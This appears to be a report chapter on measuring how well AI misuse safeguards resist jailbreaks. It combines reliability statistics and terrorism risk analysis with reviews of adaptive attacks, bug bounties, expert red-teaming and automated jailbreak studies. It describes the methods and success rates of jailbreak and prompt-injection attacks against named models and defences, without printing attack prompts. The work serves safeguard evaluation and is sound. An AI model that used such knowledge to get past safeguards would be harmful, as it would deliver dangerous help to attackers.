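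IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, divides this probability into four *safety integrity levels*. At level 1, a system that rarely has to act must fail on fewer than one demand in 10. The limit is ten times lower at each higher level, reaching one demand in 10,000 at level 4. Designers choose the level by working out how much risk the system has to remove.

Engineers can check software against such a target by testing it on inputs in the same proportions as in real use. If 2% of the real demands on a shutdown system come from a stuck valve, about 2% of the tests should too. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, IEC 61508 recommends this statistical testing, most strongly at level 4, with the caveat that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

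### The rule of three

A good system may pass every test, and engineers then need to know how low a failure rate the clean record supports. Suppose the system fails each of n independent tests with probability p. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound on p is the value that would give a clean record only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

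p ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this the *rule of three*, and FAR.AI applies it to its own tests of AI models. (A 95% bound doesn't mean that the true rate has a 95% chance of being lower, which also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.) The rule shows how many tests in a row a system must pass to support each integrity level:

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Clean tests needed |
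|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% | about 30 |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% | about 300 |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 3,000 |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | about 30,000 |

Suppose a developer sends its model 10,000 ordinary harmful requests, of the kind untrained users type, and the model answers none. The upper bound is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, which is within level 3. But if the true rate were 0.03%, someone making 3,000 independent tries would have a 59% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.9997^3000). An attacker who automates the work can easily make 3,000 tries, so the test result doesn't rule out a better-than-even chance that such an attacker would succeed.

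The bound also depends on the tests being independent. If the developer wrote 100 requests and reworded each of them 100 times, and the safeguards treat all the rewordings alike, it has effectively run only 100 tests, and the bound is 3%. The bound has to account for grading errors too. If the grader misses about a quarter of jailbreaks, as the one used by Timm and colleagues did, the bound rises from 0.03% to about 0.04%.

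### How much testing would be enough

Some industries need failure rates far below anything in the table. The requirement that Littlewood and Strigini found quoted most often was for civil aircraft, at fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement isn't excessive.

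Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked what someone with no prior opinion about a program should believe after watching it run for t₀ hours without a failure. Under their assumptions, the chance that it runs for another t hours without one is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours but only a 0.1% chance of lasting another million. Testers would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years, before it had an even chance of lasting another billion. Better statistical methods wouldn't help much, because the problem is a lack of evidence.

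An observer could reach a higher figure by starting with a strong belief that the program is reliable, but most of the confidence would then come from that belief, which needs its own justification. A good record with earlier products adds only limited confidence. If a company's last five products all met the target, and the observer began with no opinion of the company's methods, the chance that the next one will meet it is 6/7, or about 86%. That figure assumes that the new product resembles the old ones.

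The guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry at the time dealt with the problem by not letting operators assume that software would fail on fewer than one demand in 10,000, however good it was. Operators who needed a lower figure had to add separate protection. AI developers also combine safeguards, but multiplying their failure rates is valid only if the failures are independent. If an input classifier and an output classifier each independently miss 1% of harmful requests, only 0.01% get past both. But when separate teams wrote programs for the same task, the gain in reliability was much smaller than independence would imply. An input that is difficult for one program tends to be difficult for the others, and an attacker can look for those inputs.

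Running enough tests is easier for a chat model than for an aircraft, because a program can send 30,000 requests with little effort. A developer could use those tests to support a claim that the failure rate is at most one in 10,000, but only if attackers sent the same kinds of requests as the testers.

### Attackers choose their inputs

Reliability engineers treat a failure rate as specific to the environment in which it was measured. Littlewood and Strigini wrote that the same operating system can be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that nobody knew how to test a program in one environment and predict its reliability in another. A failure rate measured on ordinary requests is therefore weak evidence of how often a safeguard will fail against attackers, who send different requests.

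Attackers also search for inputs that cause failures. In data on some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running time. An engineer concerned only with accidents can ignore such a fault, but an attacker who finds it may be able to trigger it every time. The failure rate in normal use measures how often people trigger faults by accident, so a low rate does not show that a system will resist attack.

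An attacker can also learn from failed attempts. Suppose a lock has 10,000 possible combinations. A random guess has a 0.01% chance of opening it, so random guessing takes 10,000 tries on average. If the lock also showed whether each guess was too high or too low, each try could rule out half of the remaining combinations, and anyone could open it within 14 tries. A single random guess has the same chance of success with or without this feedback. An attacker rarely learns that much from a model's refusals, but anything they do learn makes their next try better than a random one. A calculation that treats the tries as independent leaves this out.

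A safeguard's failure rate can jump when other attackers copy a successful method. Suppose a chat service receives 10,000 harmful requests a day and answers one of them, a failure rate of 0.01%. Then someone publishes a universal jailbreak that works nine times in ten. If half of the next day's harmful requests use it, the service answers about 4,500 of them, and the failure rate rises to 45% even though the safeguards haven't changed. Mechanical parts rarely fail this way, because a valve sticking at one power station doesn't make valves at other stations stick.

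### The dispute over terrorism risk

Terrorism analysts have argued for years about whether they can apply failure probabilities to people who plan. In 2006, the US Department of Homeland Security completed its first bioterrorism risk assessment. According to *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008), dozens of weapons experts estimated the probability of each step in an attack, such as terrorists choosing a given target, choosing a given pathogen or managing to acquire it. A computer model multiplied the probabilities along each branch of a tree of possible events, and the assessment ranked 28 pathogens by the resulting risk. This method, *probabilistic risk assessment*, came from the study of nuclear accidents.

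The Department of Homeland Security had asked for an independent review of its bioterrorism risk assessment. The National Research Council's *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008) found mathematical mistakes, models far more detailed than the data could support, and basic problems with how the assessment represented terrorists. The department replied that it would adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations.

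Parnell and his co-authors, who had sat on the review committee, objected most to experts estimating the probability of a terrorist's decisions as they would the probability of an earthquake. They argued that experts using this method before September 2001 would have given each step of the plot a small probability, and that multiplying these would have made the risk look insignificant. This argument is only partly convincing, because any single plot among thousands ought to get a small probability, and the total risk can still be large. But the committee was right that terrorists choose the plan that seems most likely to achieve their goals, so their choices don't behave like independent random events.

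*Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox, 2008) makes a related criticism of the formula in its title, which multiplies the probability of an attack by the probability that it succeeds and the damage it would do. The formula ignores correlations between these three numbers, which may all be high together because attackers prefer targets where they expect to succeed and do the most damage.

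Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended the approach. They called expected losses a useful first indicator of risk. They also argued that every probability depends on what the analyst knows, and that there is "no fundamental difference" in this respect between terrorists and natural hazards. This argument has some merit. A person can give a probability for a coin that someone has already tossed and covered, and an analyst can do the same for a decision that a terrorist has already made. The department also has a limited budget, and if it protects one port rather than another, it has implicitly judged where protection will do the most good.

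Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied with counterexamples. In one, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, but the ranking becomes wrong once an attacker knows it. The attacker avoids the top two, because the defender will be ready for them, and the bottom two, because they are unlikely to work, and carries out the third.

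Keeping the estimates secret does not solve the problem, because the attacker may be able to find out for himself whether an attack will work. Suppose attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and either would kill a million people if it succeeded. The defender can cut the deaths from one of them to 100,000, or from both to 200,000. On the standard analysis, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should defend only against B. But suppose the attacker can first learn whether B will work. He then attempts B if it will (a 60% chance) and A otherwise. Defending only against B saves 540,000 lives on average (0.6 × 900,000), while defending against both saves 576,000 (0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000). If the attacker could learn little in advance, defending only against B would be correct.

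Past success rates can mislead too. In another of their examples, attacks of type A have succeeded 46% of the time and attacks of type B 11%, so the defender strengthens its protection against A. But skilled attackers had mostly chosen A and unskilled ones B. Each group succeeds more often with B, and the new defences push both groups towards it. A developer could make the same mistake with its red-team results. If its best testers mostly attacked the chemical weapons classifier and its beginners mostly attacked the biological one, the chemical classifier could look weaker even though both groups found the biological one easier to beat.

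Ezell replied in a letter that intelligence analysts obviously take account of what terrorists know, and that toy examples don't prove that other methods would work on real problems. Brown and Cox (2011) quote the letter in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful* and respond that analysts can't take account of things they don't know themselves, and that one counterexample is enough to refute a general claim.

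Brown and Cox's examples refute the claim that attackers raise no new problem. But Ezell's complaint about scale is a fair criticism of the alternatives, since the examples assume that the defender has a complete list of the attacks and often knows what the attacker can find out. Brown and Cox also calculate with probabilities. The two sides disagree mainly about whether to ask experts directly how likely an attack is or to work it out from a model of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. The National Academies' *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010) took a middle position. It called threat, vulnerability and consequence a suitable way to break risk down, but treated risk as some function of the three, not necessarily their product, and cited Cox on pitfalls that might invalidate results.

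The critics' argument seems stronger for AI safeguards than for bioterrorism. The department originally classified its assessment as secret, but AI companies publish many of their test results, and anyone with an account can probe a public model. An attacker can therefore do the kind of research that overturned the standard recommendation in the example of attacks A and B.

### Measuring effort instead of time

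A computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, so months without one are weak evidence of security. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, therefore proposed measuring the effort an attacker spends before a breach instead of the time a component runs before it fails. An engineer could then estimate the average effort needed for the next breach, or the probability that a system resists a given amount of attacker effort.

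Predicting breaches per year also requires estimating how much effort attackers will spend in a year. Littlewood and colleagues leave that out because it depends on who the attackers are and is hard to know. The main advantage of their approach is that it lets a developer's red team study how much effort its safeguards withstand, while people who know more about criminals and terrorists separately estimate how much effort those groups will spend. Budget claims have the same form, and the safety case by Clymer and colleagues also starts from attacker effort.

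An attacker's effort combines money, time, skill and experience, and there is no obvious way to put these on one scale. A bribe takes almost no time, and its chance of success depends on its size. An attacker can also practise on a different system, where the defender can't see or count the effort. *Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) reports a pilot experiment to gather data on breaches. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) describes two experiments on the problems of measuring attackers' effort and rewards.

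Littlewood's group advised starting with systems that need only modest security, because only those suffer enough breaches to study. Safeguards against biological weapons need very high security, so they would probably suffer too few. A developer would also need separate estimates of the effort to find a jailbreak and the effort to copy one, like the separate scores in the smartcard scheme.

### Modelling the attacker's choice

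The committee that reviewed the bioterrorism assessment proposed three kinds of model, including a game-theoretic one. In each, the analyst enters the terrorists' goals and options, and the model calculates what they would do, so experts don't have to guess how likely each choice is. Cox recommends a two-level version, in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and then chooses the defence for which that response does the least damage.

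The time the easiest attack takes is a better guide to what to fix than a count of past attempts. Suppose attackers can get the same harmful help by two routes. The first takes 100 hours and the second takes 40, but 80% of past attempts used the first because it is better known. A developer that can double the time one route takes might choose the first because most attempts used it. Attackers who compare the routes would then use the second, which still takes 40 hours. If the developer strengthens the second route instead, the easiest attack takes 80 hours.

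The method is less useful for judging whether the safeguards are good enough, because it needs a list of the routes, and the most worrying jailbreak is one that isn't on the list. Brown and Cox suggest *robust optimisation* when the probabilities are uncertain. The defender considers every set of probabilities that fits what it knows, and picks the action with the smallest worst-case expected loss. This works better for unknown probabilities than for unknown attacks. If a developer adds "a universal jailbreak nobody has thought of" to the list, the worst case is that the safeguards do nothing, and the analysis would give the same answer however much work the developer had put into them.

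### Extrapolating from repeated attempts

Since about 2024, researchers have also studied how an attacker's success grows with the number of tries. They send each harmful request to a model many times with random variations and measure the share of requests that succeed at least once. If the results follow a regular curve, a test with 100 tries per request might predict the share that would succeed within 10,000.

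The average success rate is not enough to draw that curve. Suppose half of the requests succeed on 1% of tries and the other half on 0.01%, for an average of about 0.5%. In 1,000 tries, nearly all of the first half would succeed at least once but only about 10% of the second half, or 55% overall. Applying the average rate to every request would give 99%. Predictions for large numbers of tries therefore depend on how many requests have very low success rates, and a short test provides little information about those because few of them succeed.

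Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes earlier findings that resistance to repeated tries follows a *power law*, in which every tenfold increase in tries cuts the share of requests that an AI system still resists by roughly the same factor. One team had used the power law to predict the results of a thousand tries from a hundred. Biroli finds that the factor changes as the tries increase. In his model, resistance eventually falls faster than a fixed power law predicts, so a developer who extrapolated from a short test could overestimate how well its safeguards would hold up. The model uses five numbers for each AI system, and it described all five systems he tested. Fitted to results from up to 100 variations of each request, it predicted the results for 10,000.

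Those were small, openly available models, and Biroli set the strength of the variations so that typically 1–5% of tries succeeded. A developer whose safeguards stop nearly everything would have far fewer successes to fit a curve to. He also says his model doesn't describe attacks that improve step by step. Extrapolation therefore improves on the plain rate for an attacker who makes many random tries, but it can't predict how well an attacker who learns will do.

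### Where a plain failure rate still works

Many people who send a harmful request type an ordinary question and give up when the model refuses. Littlewood and colleagues thought the usual reliability methods could handle accidental breaches, and these users are a similar case because they don't choose their requests to defeat the safeguards. If they send 50,000 harmful requests a month and the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.03%, the model will answer no more than about 15 of them in an average month. Developers can test the safeguards on requests from their own logs, but a sample that contains only requests their classifiers flagged will make the safeguards look better than they are.

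A plain rate also suits false alarms, since a biologist with a legitimate question isn't trying to make a classifier block it. Developers can run the same set of ordinary requests after each update to check that nothing got worse. Because an attacker can always send an ordinary request, the plain rate gives a lower limit on what attackers can achieve. If a model answers 5% of ordinary harmful requests, a reviewer can reject its safeguards without hiring a red team.

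A low failure rate among unskilled users holds only while they keep sending ordinary requests. Once somebody publishes a jailbreak that a beginner can copy, the developer has to measure the rate again.

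## What adaptive and human testing has shown

The easiest way to imitate an attacker is to send the model a collection of jailbreaks that worked in the past and count how many still work. A developer can repeat this test after every update and compare the scores. But a fixed test set usually makes a defence look better than it is. The defence's developers have often seen the collection, or one like it, and may have trained on it. The jailbreaks also target older models. And when a jailbreak fails, an adaptive attacker would study the defence and try something else, which a fixed test set can't do.

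A developer might train a classifier to recognise 1,000 published jailbreaks, test it on the same 1,000 and report that none succeeded. This test shows that someone who copies one of those jailbreaks will probably fail, but not whether a new one would work.

### Twelve defences, tested again

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 recent defences with methods chosen and adjusted for each one. Most of the original developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

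The researchers carried out the attacks themselves, mostly with programs that revised their attempts based on the results. They also ran a paid contest for human attackers, described below. Their access ranged from seeing only the model's replies to seeing its inner workings, and when they attacked filters, the program was also given the filter's confidence level. They set no general limit on computing power, though one of their main programs stopped after 800 messages per task. They mostly used each original paper's test of success, and they checked the successful attacks by hand.

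MetaSecAlign's developers reported that attacks succeeded 2% of the time on a fixed test of the defence. In the same setting, the adaptive program succeeded 96% of the time. PIGuard, the most resistant filter, still let through 71% of attacks. Data Sentinel's developers had run some adaptive attacks of their own, and the defence caught almost all of them, but Nasr and colleagues got past it in every case. A developer who reports "adaptive testing" may therefore have used weak attackers, so a reviewer needs to know how hard those attackers tried.

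A fixed test can also fail to show which defences are better. When the researchers tested GPT-5 Mini, a small OpenAI model, the fixed attacks never succeeded, either with any of the seven defences or with none. The adaptive program succeeded on 75% of tasks with no defence and on 47% to 81% with one, depending on the defence.

Telling the program how a defence worked also helped, raising its success rate against one called MELON from 76% to 95%. This supports the rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the enemy knows the design. A developer whose testers lacked those details would have overestimated MELON's strength.

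These results apply only partly to misuse safeguards. Most of the 12 defences protect against *prompt injection*, in which a third party plants instructions in something the model reads, such as an email, to make it act against its user. Only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. Attacks on them had success rates of 98% and 100%, respectively, on a standard set of harmful requests. However, neither defence resembles the layered classifiers that large companies now use.

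Nasr and colleagues also tested whether the defences could be broken and left open how much effort that takes, but their data give some idea. In the tests with the 800-message limit, the median successful attack took between 13 and 110 messages, depending on the model and the defence, so a successful attack would typically have taken little effort for someone who had the program.

### Paid attackers against Anthropic's classifiers

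*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a much larger human test, on a prototype of the kind of classifier that Anthropic later deployed with Claude Opus 4. Anthropic invited 405 people to a bug bounty, and about 183 actively took part. Some were professors or experienced red teamers, and others were newcomers. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours on it over two months (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417).

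The participants knew how the system was built and received ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a jailbreak, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as much for harmful detail as the average answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, participants learned which answers had counted and could then submit once more.

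None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Anthropic required as much detail as the unguarded model gave, no single report answered more than five, and no participant answered more than six across all their reports.

This was a strong result, but the prototype was commercially unusable because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The test showed that classifiers could resist capable attackers if the company accepted a very large number of false alarms.

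One report at first seemed to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic traced it to a fault in the surrounding software, which showed users a little text after the classifier had flagged it, so Anthropic did not count the report. That was reasonable in a test of the classifiers. But an attacker benefits whichever part fails, so a developer who claims that its whole system prevents misuse should count such a report against the claim.

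Each participant also put in less effort than the total suggests. Active participants averaged about 26 hours each, and the $95,000 that Anthropic paid out comes to roughly $20 an hour. Participants received full credit for an answer with half the detail, so they had little reason to look for more. On the other hand, the most successful reports mostly scored by exploiting the automatic grader, and Sharma and colleagues believe that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

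In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demonstration with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it. Two days in, the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get through all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody had succeeded after five days, but four participants got through all eight in the last two days, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

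Anthropic pointed out two ways the demonstration was easier than a real attack. An automatic grader immediately told participants whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real novice would have to follow the instructions to find out. The company also left the classifiers unchanged all week, but in a real service it could have investigated suspicious users and blocked the jailbreaks they found.

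The fairest short description of the result is that one of 339 participants found a universal jailbreak within a week. The total of 3,700 hours overstates the effort needed, because most of it came from people who failed, and nobody can have spent more than 168 hours on a seven-day challenge. The winners' own hours would understate it, because an attacker can't know in advance that they will succeed.

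The demonstration also provides a check on automated testing with a fixed set of jailbreaks. Sharma and colleagues had tested an updated version of the classifiers, also designed to block help with chemical weapons, on thousands of computer-generated jailbreaks. Fewer than 5% succeeded. No single method got answers to all ten test questions, and they took this to suggest that the classifiers would also resist universal jailbreaks. In the demonstration, people who could adapt their attacks found a universal jailbreak against a similar system within days.

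### The successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reports how Anthropic's later designs did in further bounties. Participants had direct access to the guarded model and tried to get it to answer eight questions, for a top reward that ranged from $25,000 to $35,000. An answer again counted if it scored at least half as high as an unguarded model's. The paper calls a jailbreak a "high-risk vulnerability" if it gets answers to more than five of the eight questions.

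| Design | Attempts | High-risk jailbreaks | Per 100,000 attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | 4 |
| One classifier that sees both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Cheap classifier first, better one second | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Final version | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |

Participants reported that the four universal jailbreaks against the first design took an average of 27 hours each, and that the one against the second design took 100 hours. The single high-risk jailbreak against the final version took 30 hours, out of an estimated 1,736 hours of testing in total. The third design largely withstood the bounty's participants, but experts outside the bounty who used automated tools and put in substantial effort found universal jailbreaks in it.

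The final version refused only 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Unlike the 2025 prototype, it was practical for a company to run.

The evidence that the final version is more robust than earlier designs is weaker than it looks in the table. If the final version had been as weak as the first design, 198,000 attempts would have produced 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. If it had been as strong as the third design, that chance would have been about 48%. So there is moderate evidence that the final version improves on the first design, but almost none that it improves on the third.

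Even these figures rest on the assumption that the attempts are independent, although thousands may come from one person pursuing one idea. Anthropic also changed the bounties between designs by replacing four of the eight questions, raising the rewards for universal jailbreaks, and giving participants sample questions with the grading criteria, which it found improved their submissions.

### How many hours an expert needs

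The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* measures robustness by the time an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. The institute's testers attack leading models in partnership with the companies that make them. In the published comparison, a jailbreak counted if it got a model to comply with a large share of requests related to biological misuse. This took an expert 10 minutes for one model, using a weakness that was already public, and more than seven hours for a model released six months later, which required a new jailbreak.

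The institute describes this as a 40-fold difference in effort. That is real progress if typical, but the ratio rests on a single time for each model, and another expert might have needed much more or less time. The ratio also partly compares looking up a jailbreak with inventing one. If the public method had stopped working on the first model, the expert might have needed hours there too.

Seven hours is also only a working day. The institute expects a novice would need far longer, which is plausible, but it gives no measured figure. A developer that claims to stop novices would have to supply one.

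Not all models improved. Basic, widely available jailbreaks worked on some other recent systems, and the institute often found it much easier to get help with harms other than biological ones. It had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, and in 2026 it found them again in GPT-5.6, often within hours. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. In data from a public contest, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks the company's effort on safeguards matters most, so a developer can't infer from a model's capability that its safeguards are good.

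Comparing the seven hours with the bounty results shows that total testing hours mean little unless we know who did the testing. If a developer reports 4,000 hours without a universal jailbreak, a reviewer should ask how many of those hours came from people who could have done what the institute's expert did in a day.

### An attacker with no people in it

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, June 2026, later revised) tested Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 with a fully automated attack. The attacker was an openly available language model without refusal training, using the kind of access any customer could have. It tried 7,826 harmful requests, ranging from insults to malware, and revised each failed request a small number of times.

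The study included fixed and adaptive tests of the same models on the same requests. Fixed disguises succeeded in 0.17% of about 47,000 attempts against Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. The strongest adaptive method succeeded on 8.5% and 5.0% of the requests, respectively. The adaptive rate was about 50 times the fixed rate for Opus 4.8 and well over 100 times for Fable 5.

These rates depend on how answers are judged harmful. During the attack, an automatic scorer flagged apparent successes. Five other language models from five companies then checked each one, and Franco counted it only if at least four classified it as harmful. This panel confirmed between 16% and 60% of the flagged answers, depending on the model and the method, so the reported rates would have been roughly two to six times as high without the second check.

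The judges disagreed a good deal among themselves. The strictest called 20% of the flagged answers harmful and the most lenient 67%. On the two methods that Franco ran in full against every model, the success rate against Opus 4.8 was 10.4% if one judge's vote was enough, 5.8% with four and 1.4% if all five had to agree. Fable 5 did better than Opus 4.8 at every threshold, so the ranking of these two is more reliable than either number. (An earlier version of the study used three judges, one of whom confirmed at least 99% of everything it saw, so its vote carried almost no information.)

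The panel could remove false successes but couldn't recover real ones the first scorer had missed, because it never received them. Franco read some of the confirmed answers, but nobody has checked a large sample by hand.

Fable 5's advantage also needs careful interpretation, because it replied to only 56% of the hostile messages, compared with 91% for Opus 4.8. Among messages that got a reply, the strongest method succeeded about 10% of the time against both models. Blocking an attack protects the public whatever the reason for the block. But a model can also achieve a low attack success rate by refusing many requests of all kinds, so a reviewer needs to see the false alarm rate as well.

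Franco's results show that someone with free software and no expertise can get some harmful answers. They don't test Anthropic's own claim, because getting an answer to one request is not a universal jailbreak and he did not model all the filters and monitoring around a model in a real service. The revised study adds Fable 5.1, which did worse than Fable 5 (8.2% against 2.7% on the same two methods). Franco had switched to a newer attacking model by then, so the size of the drop in robustness is uncertain, but a developer can't assume that a new version is at least as robust as the last.

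### What people find and what programs find

Nasr and colleagues compared human testers with their programs by also running a public contest. More than 500 people took part online, attacking AI agents built on ten models, some of them protected by one of five defences. Nobody told the participants that there might be a defence. An attack succeeded if the agent carried out the attacker's instruction as well as its user's. The shortest successful attack on each challenge earned $200, and the best overall score earned $8,000.

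People and the search program both attempted the same 29 combinations of task, model and defence. For each combination, at least one person succeeded, while the program succeeded on 69% of them. Three people tried all 29. The best of them succeeded on 75%, and the other two did worse than the program. The contestants as a group therefore beat the program easily, but a typical contestant probably would not have. The comparison also slightly favours the group, because up to several hundred people attempted each task while the program had one run at it.

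The same contest shows how misleading a success rate per attempt can be. In the MELON challenge, no more than 2.4% of submissions succeeded against any model with the defence in place. Someone advertising MELON could truthfully say that it had stopped over 97% of human attacks. With another defence, PromptGuard, submissions against most of the models succeeded more often than they did without it. This is probably because different people, with different ideas, attempted the two versions, rather than because the defence helped attackers.

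People seem to be better than programs at inventing new attacks. Nasr and colleagues looked briefly through the program's attacks and noticed no completely new strategy. The institute's expert needed a new jailbreak for the harder of the two models and produced one. People also notice faults that a program isn't designed to find, like the software error in Anthropic's first bounty.

Programs can test a wider range of requests than people can. Anthropic's human testers worked on eight or ten questions at a time, and the choice of questions matters a great deal. In the first bounty, four reports succeeded on the hardest question and over 30 on the easiest. Franco's program tried thousands of requests and found that 27% of attempts to get help with phishing and ransomware from Opus 4.8 succeeded, far above the model's average. A team with ten questions about biological weapons would have missed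 this. A program can also start testing again the day after an update, while a human team would need weeks.

People may not remain better than programs at inventing attacks. Programs have long been better than people at fooling image-recognition systems, and language models were the exception. According to Anthropic's own comparison, its automated system had caught up with its bounty participants by October 2026.

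In a safety case, each kind of test can support a different claim:

- A fixed test set can support the claim that known jailbreaks no longer work, and can warn a developer that an update has broken something. A bad score is enough to reject a safeguard, but a good one says little about new attacks.
- An adaptive program can support a claim about how often attackers with similar tools will succeed, over many topics and versions. Its successes count directly against a claim about novices, because a novice can run a program too.
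- Skilled people can support a budget claim, since their hours and abilities can be compared with those of the attacker in the claim. Their results cover only the version and the questions they worked on.

A developer learns more by combining human and automated testing. If a person finds a jailbreak that works on three questions, a program can try it on 3,000 to show whether it is universal.

### What makes a red team good evidence

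Red teamers' failure to get past a safeguard is evidence that it works only if they were likely to succeed where a real attacker would have. The example safety case by Clymer and colleagues therefore relies on red teamers who are more competent than the novices they stand in for. Such people are easy to find when the claim is about novices, but much harder to find when it is about a government's hackers, whom few companies could hire. A team's average skill can also be misleading, because a team of two experts and 98 beginners may be better than a novice on average even though beginners put in nearly all the hours.

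Skilled testers also have to try hard, and hourly pay rewards them whether or not they succeed. A developer should instead pay for the kind of success that the safety case is about. The contest run by Nasr and colleagues gave more points for shorter attacks, which led people to work on brevity. Anthropic's first bounty gave full credit for answers with half the detail. In later bounties, according to Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic added a 5% bonus for each answer that reached 75% of an unguarded model's score, and moved money from narrow jailbreaks to universal ones. Rewards also have to be competitive with what a good attacker could earn elsewhere in the same time.

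A red team should have nothing to gain from the release. An employee with shares in the company may lose money by finding a serious jailbreak the week before a launch. An outside firm has a weaker conflict of interest, though it may hope for another contract from the same client. Paying for success also helps, since it gives both the employee and the firm a reason to find the jailbreak.

Testers need full knowledge of the safeguards, as MELON illustrates. Nasr and colleagues recommend that companies tell their human attackers about every defence in the system. The contestants in their own study lacked this information, so they did worse than they might have.

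Schneier's rule about cipher designers is also a reason to have people other than the builders attack a safeguard. But builders often know where the weak points are, so Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend time attacking their own defences. The two pieces of advice are compatible if the builders list every weakness they suspect and give the list to a separate team.

No red team can spend as many hours as all the world's attackers combined. In 2025, Google DeepMind gave its red team extra advantages to offset its limited time. Anthropic's automatic grader gave testers a similar advantage, although the company offered it for other reasons. Nobody knows how many unaided hours an hour with such help is worth, and a developer can be tempted to pick a generous figure. It could instead measure the figure by giving the grader to a randomly chosen half of its testers. If they find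 jailbreaks in a fifth of the time the others need, the developer has a reason to count each of their hours as five unaided hours.

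## What may be concluded when attackers find nothing

Even a skilled, well-paid team with full knowledge of the safeguards may find no jailbreaks. Developers hope for a *null result*, in which a test campaign records no successful attacks, but it can also occur because the testers tried the wrong attacks or the grader missed successful ones.

In FAR.AI's July 2026 test, the same attacks produced null results for two models and many successes against two others. Timm and colleagues drew 1,000 random combinations from a pool of 67 jailbreak techniques, added 500 chosen by an expert, and tried all 1,500 on each model in all five domains. The table shows how many were universal in at least one domain.

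| Model | Of 1,000 random combinations | Of 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

To save money, FAR.AI first tried each combination on eight requests per domain. If at least four succeeded, it tried 24 other requests, and if half of those succeeded, it tried the full set of 72.

The successes against Grok and Gemini make the zeros more convincing, because they show that the attacks and the test software worked. A developer that tests only its own model could get the same reassurance by having its testers also attack a version with weakened safeguards.

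### A minimum bar

FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards along with the results. To meet it, a developer must stop fixed combinations of known techniques from reliably getting detailed help in these domains. Several developers already do this with defences they have described publicly.

If a model fails the AI Security Leaderboard's test, someone with cheap automated tools can find a universal jailbreak, and the developer could have prevented it by copying its competitors. A pass is much less informative. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) calls the ranking "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

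Failing to find a jailbreak can be weak evidence that none exists. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.6 Sol, but the UK AI Security Institute, which had inside information about the safeguards, had found some in every round of its own tests of GPT-5.6. The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* says that a determined expert needs weeks to break OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, which is still within reach of a patient criminal.

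### Where "over $14,200" comes from

FAR.AI also puts a price on each result. For Grok and Gemini, it divided what it had spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gave $58 and $278. It can't divide by zero, so for the other two models it reports a lower bound of about $14,200. The calculation imagines an attacker who draws combinations at random until one proves universal:

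cost = price per attempt × attempts per combination × combinations tried

1. The attacker tries each combination on eight requests and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The survivors get a full test of 103 attempts, enough to tell a jailbreak that works on 75% of requests from one that works on 85%.

2. If U of the 1,000 combinations are universal, the attacker has to go through 1,000/U of them on average. FAR.AI raises this number if the successful combinations are near-copies of each other.

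3. When FAR.AI finds no universal jailbreak, U is zero and the formula gives an infinite cost. FAR.AI then sets U to 3, the 95% upper bound from the rule of three, so the attacker goes through about 334 combinations.

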